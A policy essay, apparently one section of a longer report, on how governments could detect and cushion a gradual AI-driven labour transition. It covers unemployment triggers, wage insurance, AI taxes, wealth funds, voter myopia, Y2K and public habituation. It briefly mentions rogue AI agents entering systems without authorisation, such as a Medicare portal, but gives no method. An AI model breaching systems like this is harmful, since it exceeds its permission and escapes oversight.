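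If the United States lost 0.6 percent of its roughly 160 million jobs, about 960,000 jobs would disappear. If half the people affected go back to university, retire early or give up looking for work, they leave the labour force, and statisticians don't count them as unemployed. The unemployment rate would then rise by only about 0.3 points, to 4.3 percent.

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a recession indicator that would trigger automatic payments to households. The Sahm rule compares the average unemployment rate of the last three months with the lowest such average of the previous twelve months. A rise of at least 0.5 percentage points signals a recession. In the example, the rise is too small, so no payments would go out. If everyone affected had kept looking for work, unemployment would have risen by almost 0.6 percentage points and triggered the rule.

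Many would plausibly stop looking for work. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which about 50 IMF staff and outside experts compared a slow and a runaway spread of AI over five years. In the slow case, they expected licences, unions and political protection to keep many older workers in their jobs, while younger workers lost out and discouraged people left the labour force. This is informed guesswork, but it describes the kind of loss the Sahm rule would miss.

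The rule would also miss a rise that was slow enough. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, it would always be 0.48 points above its level a year earlier, and it would go from 4 to 8.8 percent in ten years without triggering the rule. Sahm designed the rule for recessions, which come on much faster, so this is a reason to add other triggers rather than a mistake in hers. The rule can also give false alarms. In the summer of 2024 it signalled a recession that didn't come, partly because people newly joining the labour force had raised the unemployment rate.

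### Triggers that would catch more

In the United States, the Extended Benefits programme, which Congress established in 1970, already adds weeks of payments automatically when a state's unemployment is high. Its standard trigger depends on how many insured workers are claiming ordinary benefits, so it does not count graduates who never qualified or people whose benefits have run out. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that the programme's triggers can activate late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

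A trigger based on the share of people with a job would count those who had stopped looking. If 80 percent of people aged 25 to 54 work and the economy loses 0.6 percent of its jobs evenly across ages, that share falls by

80 × 0.006 = 0.48 points,

whether or not they keep looking. Governments often use this age group because few of its members are students or pensioners. But it leaves out 22- to 24-year-olds, who are among the workers that AI seems to have affected first in the Stanford payroll data.

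A narrower trigger could work better, such as a 10 percent fall within two years in the number of people under 30 in an occupation. The 20 percent loss in the example would easily qualify if it were spread evenly across ages. But employment in a single occupation can fall for many reasons, so there would be false alarms. With 400 occupations and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each every year, there would be about four a year. That would be tolerable if the trigger only opened places on a training course, but not if it started payments to the whole country.

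Lost hours and lower pay are harder to detect. States collect earnings records from employers, but most don't ask how many hours people worked. If a designer's weekly earnings drop from $1,000 to $800, the records can't show whether he works less or earns less per hour. This may not matter much for income support, since he has lost $200 a week either way. A fall in earnings across an occupation could trigger support before economists work out the reason.

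Anthropic wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income. Its plan still uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger, because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. These are good reasons, but relying on that rate makes the plan better suited to a visible crisis than to a quiet transition.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

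Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine ideas, mostly from outside economists and policy experts, and grouped them by how severe the disruption is. Anthropic did not necessarily endorse them.

Policy ideas for nearly all scenarios include paying employers about $10,000 a year to train workers in formal trainee positions, making training costs easier to deduct from tax, and closing corporate tax loopholes. Another is faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would help Anthropic more directly than unemployed graduates. If AI caused measurable job losses and falling wages, governments could tax computing and copy the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. For a faster and more dramatic change, the ideas are public investment funds with stakes in AI, taxes on consumption and a low tax on business wealth.

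The programme modelled on trade assistance would start at about $700 million a year, or about $730 for each of the 960,000 jobs lost in the example. A $10,000 trainee place for each person who lost a job would cost $9.6 billion. The programme is designed to grow with the number of people displaced, but it would have to grow very quickly.

In June 2026, Anthropic turned this approach into its own three-tier plan, for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any past peak. Wage insurance and training grants belong to the lowest tier. At about 10 percent, the government would extend unemployment benefits and make monthly payments to people who had used them up, or who had never found a first job despite a documented search. Those payments would suit the graduate better than anything else in the plan, but unemployment in the example is 4.3 percent, so she might wait years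 for them.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its 13-page *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026. According to the summary in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, governments should first make sure existing programmes work at scale, then define cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. The summary doesn't name the thresholds, and a badly chosen one would leave the graduate waiting under this plan too.

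Two of OpenAI's other ideas fit a quiet transition better. Portable benefits would let people keep their healthcare, pension and training when they change jobs, which would help someone who gradually moves from a permanent job into several part-time ones. "Efficiency dividends" would turn productivity gains into higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) mentions a four-day week in its headline. If the designer's employer kept paying him for five days, he would benefit from losing a day of work. But employers have little reason to offer this unless they need to compete for workers.

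OpenAI calls the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page for the paper. It has since awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop them (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Suppose a scheme covers half the difference for two years. A bookkeeper who earned $60,000 and now earns $44,000 as a receptionist would get $8,000 a year. The payment gives her a reason to accept the new job quickly, and it makes up for part of a loss that the unemployment rate no longer shows. But if her old employer had kept her on and cut her pay to $44,000, she would get nothing, because wage insurance normally requires her to lose her job first.

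A 2024 study by Hyman and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that wage insurance in the United States got displaced workers back into jobs and paid for itself through higher income tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Studies of schemes in Canada and Germany had less encouraging results. We can learn little from these studies about graduates, who have no previous wage to insure.

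Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed. It cites, among other studies, a large randomised trial of programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act, an American law of the 1980s. The programmes raised adults' earnings modestly but did little or nothing for young people's. Shorter courses connected to particular employers and industries have done much better, raising incomes significantly. However, some of the best known train people for jobs in information technology, which is now among the fields most exposed to AI.

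Retraining also depends on someone knowing which jobs will last. An employer can say that it needs electricians this year, which probably helps explain why courses connected to employers work, but it can't predict much about the next twenty years. Help with finding a job is less risky because it doesn't require a long forecast, but the gains are small. Anthropic reports modest effects on earnings from career counselling and job-search assistance, and on employment from software that recommends vacancies.

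### Taxes and public shares in AI

Governments collect much of their revenue from wages. If more of the national income went to the owners of AI and less to workers, tax revenue could fall just as more people needed support. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend taxing people's income from capital more effectively and warn against blunt "robot taxes". A government would have to define a robot in order to tax it, and the tax could discourage firms from buying machines that make their workers more productive.

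The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have suggested studying taxes on AI. Anthropic describes two versions. A token tax, applied to the text and other output that AI companies sell to users, would make sense while people still did most of the consuming. If AI systems one day used much of the economy's resources themselves, a tax on computing power might work better, though it would discourage investment in useful hardware.

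In an example with invented numbers, a 5 percent tax on $200 billion of yearly AI sales would raise $10 billion, slightly more than the cost of the 960,000 trainee places. In a quiet transition, sales would grow slowly, but the number of people who need help should also grow slowly. If a company kept AGI for its own research, a token tax would raise nothing from it, but a tax on computing power would still apply.

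A public wealth fund would give citizens an income from AI without a new claim each year. The government would buy or receive shares in AI companies and other firms, and pay everyone part of the returns. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The sums needed for a whole country are enormous. To pay 260 million American adults $1,000 a year, a fund that paid out 4 percent of its value would need

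260 million × $1,000 ÷ 0.04 = $6.5 trillion.

Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticizes OpenAI's version for relying on vague mechanisms. The criticism is fair, because the hard question is who would put in the money. A government that owned a large part of the AI industry would also lose revenue whenever it restricted that industry, which could make it less willing to regulate.

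Anthropic prefers to start with individual accounts, possibly holding shares in AI companies, because investing before the disruption gives people's money time to grow. A quiet transition would provide that time, but $1,000 growing at 7 percent a year becomes only about $3,400 after 18 years. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not compensate people who lose their jobs soon.

### Measures for both slow and fast change

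No one knows how much time there will be, so Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, suggests testing policies against several futures and describes three. In the first, AI replaces some tasks, but people move into new jobs that are more productive on average. In the second, AI gradually learns to do all human work over 20 years. In the third, this takes only five years. In December 2023, he gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 percent.

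The table applies his test to the main measures. The judgements follow from the evidence above and are not Korinek's own.

| Measure | People move into new jobs | AGI after 20 years | AGI after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Useful in recessions | Too short for people who never work again | Useful at first, if states can pay quickly |
| Wage insurance | Useful | Useful until most wages fall | Of little use once there are few jobs to take |
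| Retraining | Useful where employers are hiring | Useful for some years | Skills may lose their value soon after the course |
| Accounts or a wealth fund | A modest extra income | Time to grow | Probably too small |
| A small basic income that can grow | Mostly unnecessary | Useful | Useful, if it already exists |

Korinek gives basic income as an example of a new programme that could start small and grow when necessary. Paying 260 million adults $50 a month would cost $156 billion a year. Payments that small would barely help anyone, but the government would have a working way to pay everybody. Raising them to $1,000 a month would cost $3.1 trillion a year, roughly three fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025, and would require large new taxes. A cheaper option is to keep an up-to-date register of people and their bank accounts, test it with a few small payments, and start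 regular payments only once a trigger is met.

Working payment systems would help in all of Korinek's cases. Anthropic notes that during the pandemic, many states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that took months to add emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments. In the five-year case, delays like these could take up much of the available time. Barhoumi and colleagues also want support to depend less on having had a job. This would help the graduate if AI spread slowly, and nearly everyone if it spread quickly.

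Korinek wants governments to track AI benchmarks, investment and adoption as well as the labour market. Wages alone would be a poor guide because they could keep rising until shortly before AGI, as they do in the Korinek model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted.

### What legislatures have enacted

New laws in the United States have done more to record layoffs than to replace lost wages. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three states now require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs.

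One of these laws is California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in January. Littler's *California Amends Its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that employers already have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If AI or other automation causes the layoff wholly or "in substantial part", employers will also have to state in the notice how many jobs the technology replaces, what tasks it takes over and what type of technology it is. The law doesn't define "in substantial part", so employers have some freedom to decide what counts. A company that stops hiring graduates also has no layoff to report. The state's employment department must report to the legislature on how AI affects hiring, and this may be more useful than the notices for noticing a quiet transition.

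California also passed a law on dismissals that rely mainly on an automated system. From July 2027, a person must check the system's output against other information before the employer acts on it, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The law protects workers from software errors, but it doesn't give them an income.

Congress has enacted one small measure that resembles Anthropic's proposal. In 2025 it created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. These children will start looking for work in the 2040s.

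More ambitious federal measures are still proposals. In October Senator Ron Wyden released a bill that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) adds that the bill would create "transition wages" for people who retrain after losing work to AI, and an allowance for jobseekers, such as gig workers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. The allowance is the part most relevant to a quiet transition, because people could need it even when unemployment is low.

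The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a bill, would also cover some lost hours. In most cases a full benefit would be 75 percent of the worker's earnings in her best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. Someone who used to earn $1,000 a week could get $750. If her hours fell by half and she earned $500, the state would ignore at least $250 of that when calculating her benefit. If it deducted the other $250, she would receive a $500 benefit, bringing her income back to $1,000. But the designer who went from five days to four would still earn $800, more than the full benefit, so he would get nothing from this provision. The bill has a separate section on payments for workers whose employers shorten hours instead of cutting jobs.

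Wyden will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Other proposals have also stalled, according to a New York Times report summarised in World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*. They include Democrat Mark Kelly's proposed tax on large technology companies to pay for benefits and training, and a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner that would make companies report AI-related layoffs.

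The Trump administration wants to make ordinary unemployment benefits harder to get. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* reports that claimants would have to complete at least five job-search activities a week, while many states now require two or three. The Labor Department argues that a national minimum would treat people more consistently. But more applications will not create vacancies in an occupation where firms have quietly stopped hiring.

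### The risk of helping too early

A government that designs support before it knows what AI will do may help the wrong people. If Congress had believed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would soon outperform radiologists, and had paid them to retrain, it would have spent public money moving well-paid specialists out of a profession that still needed them. Lawmakers are also more likely to hear from an organised profession than from graduates who have not yet found a job in it.

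Some forms of support could also slow useful adoption. Anthropic proposes tax credits for firms that keep workers and move them into different roles, but it admits that such incentives can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. Suppose a firm planned to dismiss five people and move 45 others into new roles. If it instead kept all 50 and collected a $5,000 credit for each, the government would pay $250,000 to save five jobs, or $50,000 per job, because the firm would have moved the other 45 anyway.

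The best approach is to provide income support without asking whether AI caused the loss of work. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends strengthening support for people who lose a job for any reason. An office worker then gets the same help whether her employer replaced her with a chatbot, lost a big customer or moved abroad, and no official has to decide which it was. If AI turns out to destroy few jobs, the money still goes to people who need it. When AI's effects are hard to see, support should also cover people who never got a job or who lost only some of their hours, though including them would cost more.

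General support need not slow adoption either. Barhoumi and colleagues expect a better safety net to make people more willing to accept AI. Workers have less reason to oppose a new system if they know they can still pay the rent.

Generous benefits might still discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites research showing that longer benefits had little such effect during the Great Recession and the pandemic. But jobs were scarce for much of those periods, so many people could not have found work however hard they looked. In a quiet transition, bookkeeping might shrink while hospitals and builders were still hiring, and longer benefits could then delay a bookkeeper's move to a new job by more than the research suggests. Wage insurance has an advantage here because it pays her only after she has taken a new job.

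## Public understanding: support for preparing against something unseen

Most preparation costs money before anyone can see what it is for. A government that replaces old computers or keeps its officials' skills up has to raise taxes or cut something else this year. If the measure works, voters notice the higher taxes or the cuts but can't see the harm it prevented. If the government does nothing and the harm occurs, it can send money to the victims, who will know that the government helped them.

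Altman has said that decisions are likely to be better when the public and its leaders have more time to debate ideas beforehand (Lagonsin, 2026, *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate*). A quiet transition would give them that time. But a politician who used it to prepare would be spending money on something most voters had not noticed, and evidence from natural disasters suggests that voters would not reward the politician for it.

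### Votes for relief, none for prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more federal spending on disaster relief or preparedness in the three years before an election. Relief meant spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness meant spending beforehand, such as on flood control or earthquake contingency plans. They combined records of this spending and of disaster damage with results from about 3,100 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for each county's usual voting habits, national conditions that year, the amount of damage and the party's previous result there.

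Relief won votes. Healy and Malhotra measured it as the natural logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so that each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. One more unit on this scale went with a gain of 0.454 percentage points. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party would therefore gain about

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points.

They estimated that a president's party gained one vote for about every $27,000 of relief, and they detected no effect of preparedness spending on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

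Yet spending on disaster preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1 percent increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the increase saved about $49.4 million and cost $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage within one cycle. Preparations such as flood walls also protect people in later cycles. After discounting those later benefits for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra estimated the total at about $15 per dollar.

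The estimate's margin of error implies that the saving in one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over the projects that the government chose, and the next project on the list might well be less useful. Even the low figure would more than cover the spending.

Healy and Malhotra's further results cast doubt on the idea that voters ignore prevention because they can't see it. Voters responded to relief only when it came as direct payments to people and businesses. Clearing debris from a town won no votes, even though it is easy to see. Large preparedness projects did no better than small ones. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term did no better than long ones, so the main problem isn't that a successor gets the credit. Voters may prefer a cheque to a service they share with everybody else. Healy and Malhotra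 had no data on news coverage, so they couldn't test whether more publicity would have helped.

If voters treat AI in the same way, income support would be the easiest preparation to win public support for, and better monitoring the hardest. A government could make use of this when testing a register of bank accounts, because it would have to send everyone a small payment. This is one of the few preparations that voters would notice and probably like. Placing outside evaluators at AI companies has no similar appeal, because voters receive nothing from them.

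### The year 2000 problem

Preparation can also lose support because it succeeds. Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900 and miscalculate a mortgage or, some people feared, shut down a power station. American organisations spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs, and estimates for the whole world range from $300 billion to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

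Time describes how relief over Y2K turned to derision after the first few days, and people began to call the problem a hoax. One programmer recalled that his company rewarded five years of work with lunch and a pen. John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's Y2K preparations, had boarded a flight on the night of the changeover to show that the country was ready. Twenty years later, he said he wouldn't have taken it if nobody had done anything about the problem.

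The official conclusion was that the money spent preparing for Y2K had been necessary. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists some failures, including delayed Medicare payments, a degraded spy satellite and trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places. But the senators admitted they were surprised by how little had failed abroad. Experts had also greatly overestimated how many of the chips built into machines would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests suggested 0.001 percent.

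The Australian economist John Quiggin doubted the Y2K danger before 2000, and he had a stronger case than people who merely noticed that nothing happened. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted because countries that did little fared about as well. Italy's Y2K committee didn't meet until February 1999, and the country had no serious trouble. He thinks most organisations should have repaired their systems when they broke, an approach called "fix on failure", and repaired in advance only the few that can't stop even briefly.

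Defenders of the repairs have two main replies. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies sent corrections to customers all over the world, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. When the research company IDC claimed that hype had cost $70 billion, the head of New Zealand's readiness commission told Barton, of the New Zealand Herald, that IDC was comparing his country with places such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers. Quiggin answers that Italy was full of computers, and that if a country could rely on other people's repairs, Australia should have done the same. That would have been good advice for Australia, but somebody had to write the corrections. Probably some of the work was essential and a lot of it was excessive, though even IDC's figure would mean less than a quarter of $300 billion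 was wasted.

Quiggin's account of why organisations spent so much seems to contradict Healy and Malhotra. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if she was right and all the blame if a system failed. One who recommended repairing everything could always credit the repairs if nothing failed in January. Managers therefore had reason to prepare too much, while voters give politicians reason to prepare too little. These incentives differ because everyone knew the date on which managers would face blame, and managers in the United States also feared lawsuits. A quiet transition has no such date, and few people could show in court which decision had harmed them, so too little preparation is a greater danger than too much.

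A fix-on-failure approach would also work poorly for AI unless institutions got better at noticing failures. A shopkeeper whose till stops working on 1 January knows at once that it needs repair, but Services Australia took weeks to learn that an agent had been inside the Medicare portal.

Almost nobody tested whether the year 2000 computer repairs were necessary, so people still argue about it. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and Quiggin found that the government's only account of the spending was a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs with benefits. An agency could have left a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counted how many failed. A government preparing for AI could similarly give new monitoring tools to half its agencies, chosen at random, a year before the rest. If the first half found forty unauthorised entries by AI agents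 and the second half found three, ministers could show voters what the money had bought. If both found three, the government could spend the money on something else.

### Getting used to gradual change

An earlier objection was that the evidence that people get used to advances in AI is mostly impressions. There is better evidence that people get used to unusual weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion messages that people in the United States posted on Twitter between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the messages about weather and compared the temperature with the county's average for the same week from 1981 to 1990.

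People wrote more about the weather when a cold week was colder than it used to be, or a hot and humid week hotter. But where the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, people no longer wrote more about it. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

People had stopped remarking on the weather without adapting to it. Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of messages that didn't mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood after five to ten years.

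A short calculation shows what a moving idea of normal does to a trend. If something changes by *b* a year and people compare today with how things were *n* years ago, they notice a change of *b* × *n*. With warming of 0.05 degrees a year and memories that are five years old on average, that is

0.05 × 5 = 0.25 degrees.

They would notice the same quarter of a degree after ten years and after sixty, when the total rise would be 3 degrees. The warming would seem more remarkable only if it sped up.

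In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested a way to make gradual climate change more noticeable. They told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the rest saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The two trends were equally strong in statistical terms, but people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph.

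The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, reports this difference as 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than one who saw the temperature graph about 61 percent of the time. That is a useful gain from redrawing a chart, but it would do little to change public opinion. With the records of five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 for the lake graphs and 6.7 for the temperature graphs.

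In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people whether they saw a point where the pattern changed. The data shifted gradually, so there was no such point, but 73 percent of people shown a lake graph saw one, compared with 56 percent of those shown a temperature graph. People can dismiss a slightly warm winter as ordinary variation, but a lake either freezes or doesn't, so a run of unfrozen years looks like an abrupt change. People who thought they saw an abrupt change also gave higher ratings.

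It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Everybody experiences the weather, but a person can go for months without using an AI system and may never see what the best ones can do. Temperatures go up and down around their trend, while AI's abilities have mostly gone up. New models also arrive with names and launch dates, which should make progress easier to notice than warming. But they arrive every few months, so people might get used to them in less than the five years that Moore and colleagues found for cold weather. The participants in the lake experiments saw eighty years of data in about two minutes and only rated its importance, without having to vote or pay for anything.

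The finding about mood probably applies best to AI, because the same mistake is just as easy to make there. If translators stop complaining that they earn less, they may have found something better to do or may only have stopped expecting anyone to be interested. Officials would have to check their earnings to know which.

The experiments also suggest how to report AI's progress. Most people learn little from hearing that a model's score on some benchmark rose from 62 to 71 percent. They might learn more from a yearly list of plain questions, such as whether an AI system can do a bookkeeper's work for a month without correction. Each answer would be "no" until the year it became "yes". But Liu and colleagues' method works partly by making a gradual change look sudden. A government that wanted to keep people's trust would publish the underlying scores next to the answers and choose the questions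 before it knew which answers would soon change.

### What people already believe

Many people already think AI matters. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. Americans were among the most worried, with 50 percent more concerned than excited. Much of the worry is about jobs. In an earlier Pew survey, 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39 percent of AI experts.

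Pew also asked people in the 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI well. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country and 53 percent trusted the European Union, but only 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Most of the leading developers are in the two least trusted countries, so a warning from the US government that AGI had arrived might do little to convince people elsewhere.

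Public support for AI rules seems strong. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 Americans in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 percent preferred faster development. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that 64 percent of 2,000 American adults thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it was proven safe.

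Respondents did not have to give up anything to answer this way. Gallup asked them to weigh safety against the speed of AI development, and few people feel they would lose anything if it slowed down. It did not ask them to weigh safety against taxes or hospital waiting times. Many of the voters Healy and Malhotra studied would presumably also have told a pollster that they wanted protection from floods. The surveys show that a government would meet little opposition if it regulated AI companies, but they are much weaker evidence that voters would reward it for spending money on preparation.

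Most of the questions are also about AI in general. A question about AGI would be hard to interpret, because respondents would define the term differently. Even those who say they expect AGI may expect it to have little effect, since most people in Halperin's survey expected AI to add only modestly to economic growth.

Information about timing may not change public support much either. In 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with about 2,400 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI to transform work by 2026, and others read 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates had little effect on how much people worried about losing their jobs or on their support for measures such as retraining and a basic income. Participants read only a single text, and people might react differently to news they heard every week for a year. But the result is evidence against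 expecting the public to demand preparation once it knows how close AGI is.

Visible events may shift public opinion more. Since 2021, Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were mainly concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2023 it had risen to 52 percent. The increase came as millions of people tried chatbots and the news was full of them. Concern then stayed almost level until the summer of 2025, although AI systems improved enormously. Perhaps everyone inclined to worry had already begun to, but we would also expect this pattern if people get used to gradual change.

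### Whether incidents change policy

Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who did much to develop the idea, studied how such events push a problem up the political agenda. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law the following year, after long failing to agree on one. The spill gave supporters of a law, who already had proposals, a reason to act at once.

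Events don't always have this effect. Liu and colleagues write that they once hoped a devastating hurricane or heat wave would finally make governments act decisively on climate change, but have been disappointed. They cite a 2024 study that found extreme weather did not make political parties pay more attention to the environment.

When an event does change policy, governments tend to prepare for a repeat of that event. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the agency shifted towards relief partly because critics of its response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on its failure to help victims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government spent heavily on firefighters, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Other federal spending on disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53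 before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

The AI incidents of 2026 have had some of the same effects. OpenAI paused some training and the Australian government accepted the recommendations of its AI review, but US Republican senators still blocked binding safety bills. Even where policy changed, it is hard to say how much the incidents contributed, because AI systems were also becoming more capable and company leaders were calling for rules. To measure the effect on public opinion, pollsters would have to compare answers to the same question from before and after July. Pew's figures make this kind of comparison possible for ChatGPT.

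The incidents also drew attention to rogue agents and computer security. If American disaster policy is a guide, governments may now prepare mainly for another break-in. A gradual loss of entry-level jobs, or of human control over decisions, would produce no such event, so people in politics who want to prepare for these losses can't count on one. Their best option is to have a proposal ready and use whatever event comes. For example, a break-in could build support for a law on reporting AI incidents, and the same law could require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI.

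### Warnings that nothing seems to confirm

It would help people to know that a calm year is weak evidence that nothing has changed, where to find an independent account of what AI systems can do, and which measures will start automatically and when. Knowing how a language model works or having an opinion on when AGI will arrive would help them less, and they could understand the situation well enough without either. An office worker who knows that a fall in earnings across her occupation will open training places can judge the news for herself, and she has a reason to object if a government quietly drops the measure.

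Repeated warnings could weaken public support for preparing. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people. People had apparently learned to ignore the sirens. People who hear a tornado warning can go to the basement, and the warning expires within hours. A chief executive's warning that society is not ready for AGI gives most people nothing to do and has no end date, so it may lose its effect sooner.

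Even accurate warnings can look false. Suppose an expert correctly says that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious disaster each year. The chance of five years without one is

0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59, or 59 percent.

Someone who advised governments to prepare for AGI would more likely than not see nothing happen for five years, and most people would conclude that she had been wrong. If governments had spent money on her advice, people would argue as they did about the Y2K bug, with some crediting the preparation and others calling the threat a hoax.

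Experts can respond by making their warnings more specific rather than keeping quiet. Amodei specified a danger and a period in his forecast about a swarm of AI agents, so people can check it. He could make it more useful by saying now what he would expect to see if better defences prevented the attack, such as many failed attempts. Otherwise, if autumn 2027 passes without an attack, only people who already agree with him will believe that defences prevented it.

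Regularly publishing near misses would help with this too. In the discussion Lagonsin reported on, an OpenAI researcher said that AI needs something like aviation's reporting systems, which record small failures so that the whole industry can learn from them. Such records also make prevention visible, because passengers can read that two aircraft came too close and that a controller separated them. A public record of AI agents that tried and failed to enter hospital computers would do the same for people who had paid for the hospital's defences.

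## Whether a sudden and a quiet transition need different policies

A government has to choose its policies before it knows whether the transition will be sudden or quiet. Some policies are useful either way, such as backup systems for hospitals, but the value of others depends much more on the kind of transition. In a sudden transition, a ban on AI models that anyone can download might keep a dangerous system away from criminals for the few months that matter. In a quiet one, the same ban would mostly leave universities and small firms dependent on a few suppliers for years.

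In November 2025, OpenAI described "two schools of thought" about AI. In the first, AI is a normal technology like the printing press or the internet, so society has time to adapt and conventional policy should work. Governments should promote innovation, protect the privacy of people's conversations with AI and defend against misuse. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than any earlier technology. Most of the same policies should still apply, but typical regulation probably couldn't achieve much. OpenAI would therefore work closely with the executive branches and AI safety institutes of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and AI that improves itself.

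OpenAI thought that the AI of the time belonged roughly in the first school and should face very few new rules. The scheme is convenient for the company, because under it normal AI needs little regulation and most regulation cannot reach extraordinary AI. But legislatures can avoid acting too late by passing a law in advance that takes effect when a specified trigger occurs. OpenAI also said that accountability to public institutions matters most in either case, and its chief scientist has since called for compulsory standards.

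### Resilience without drastic restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts ever to agree on the risks of AI. They also doubt that governments can compromise between the experts' views, because a measure that protects against one danger can make another worse. If only a few companies had powerful AI, governments might find it easier to contain a superintelligence. But those companies would gain power, and everyone else would depend on the same few systems and be exposed to the same weaknesses. They give the example of worms that spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

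They also reject the usual calculation, in which a government multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or rules for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more.

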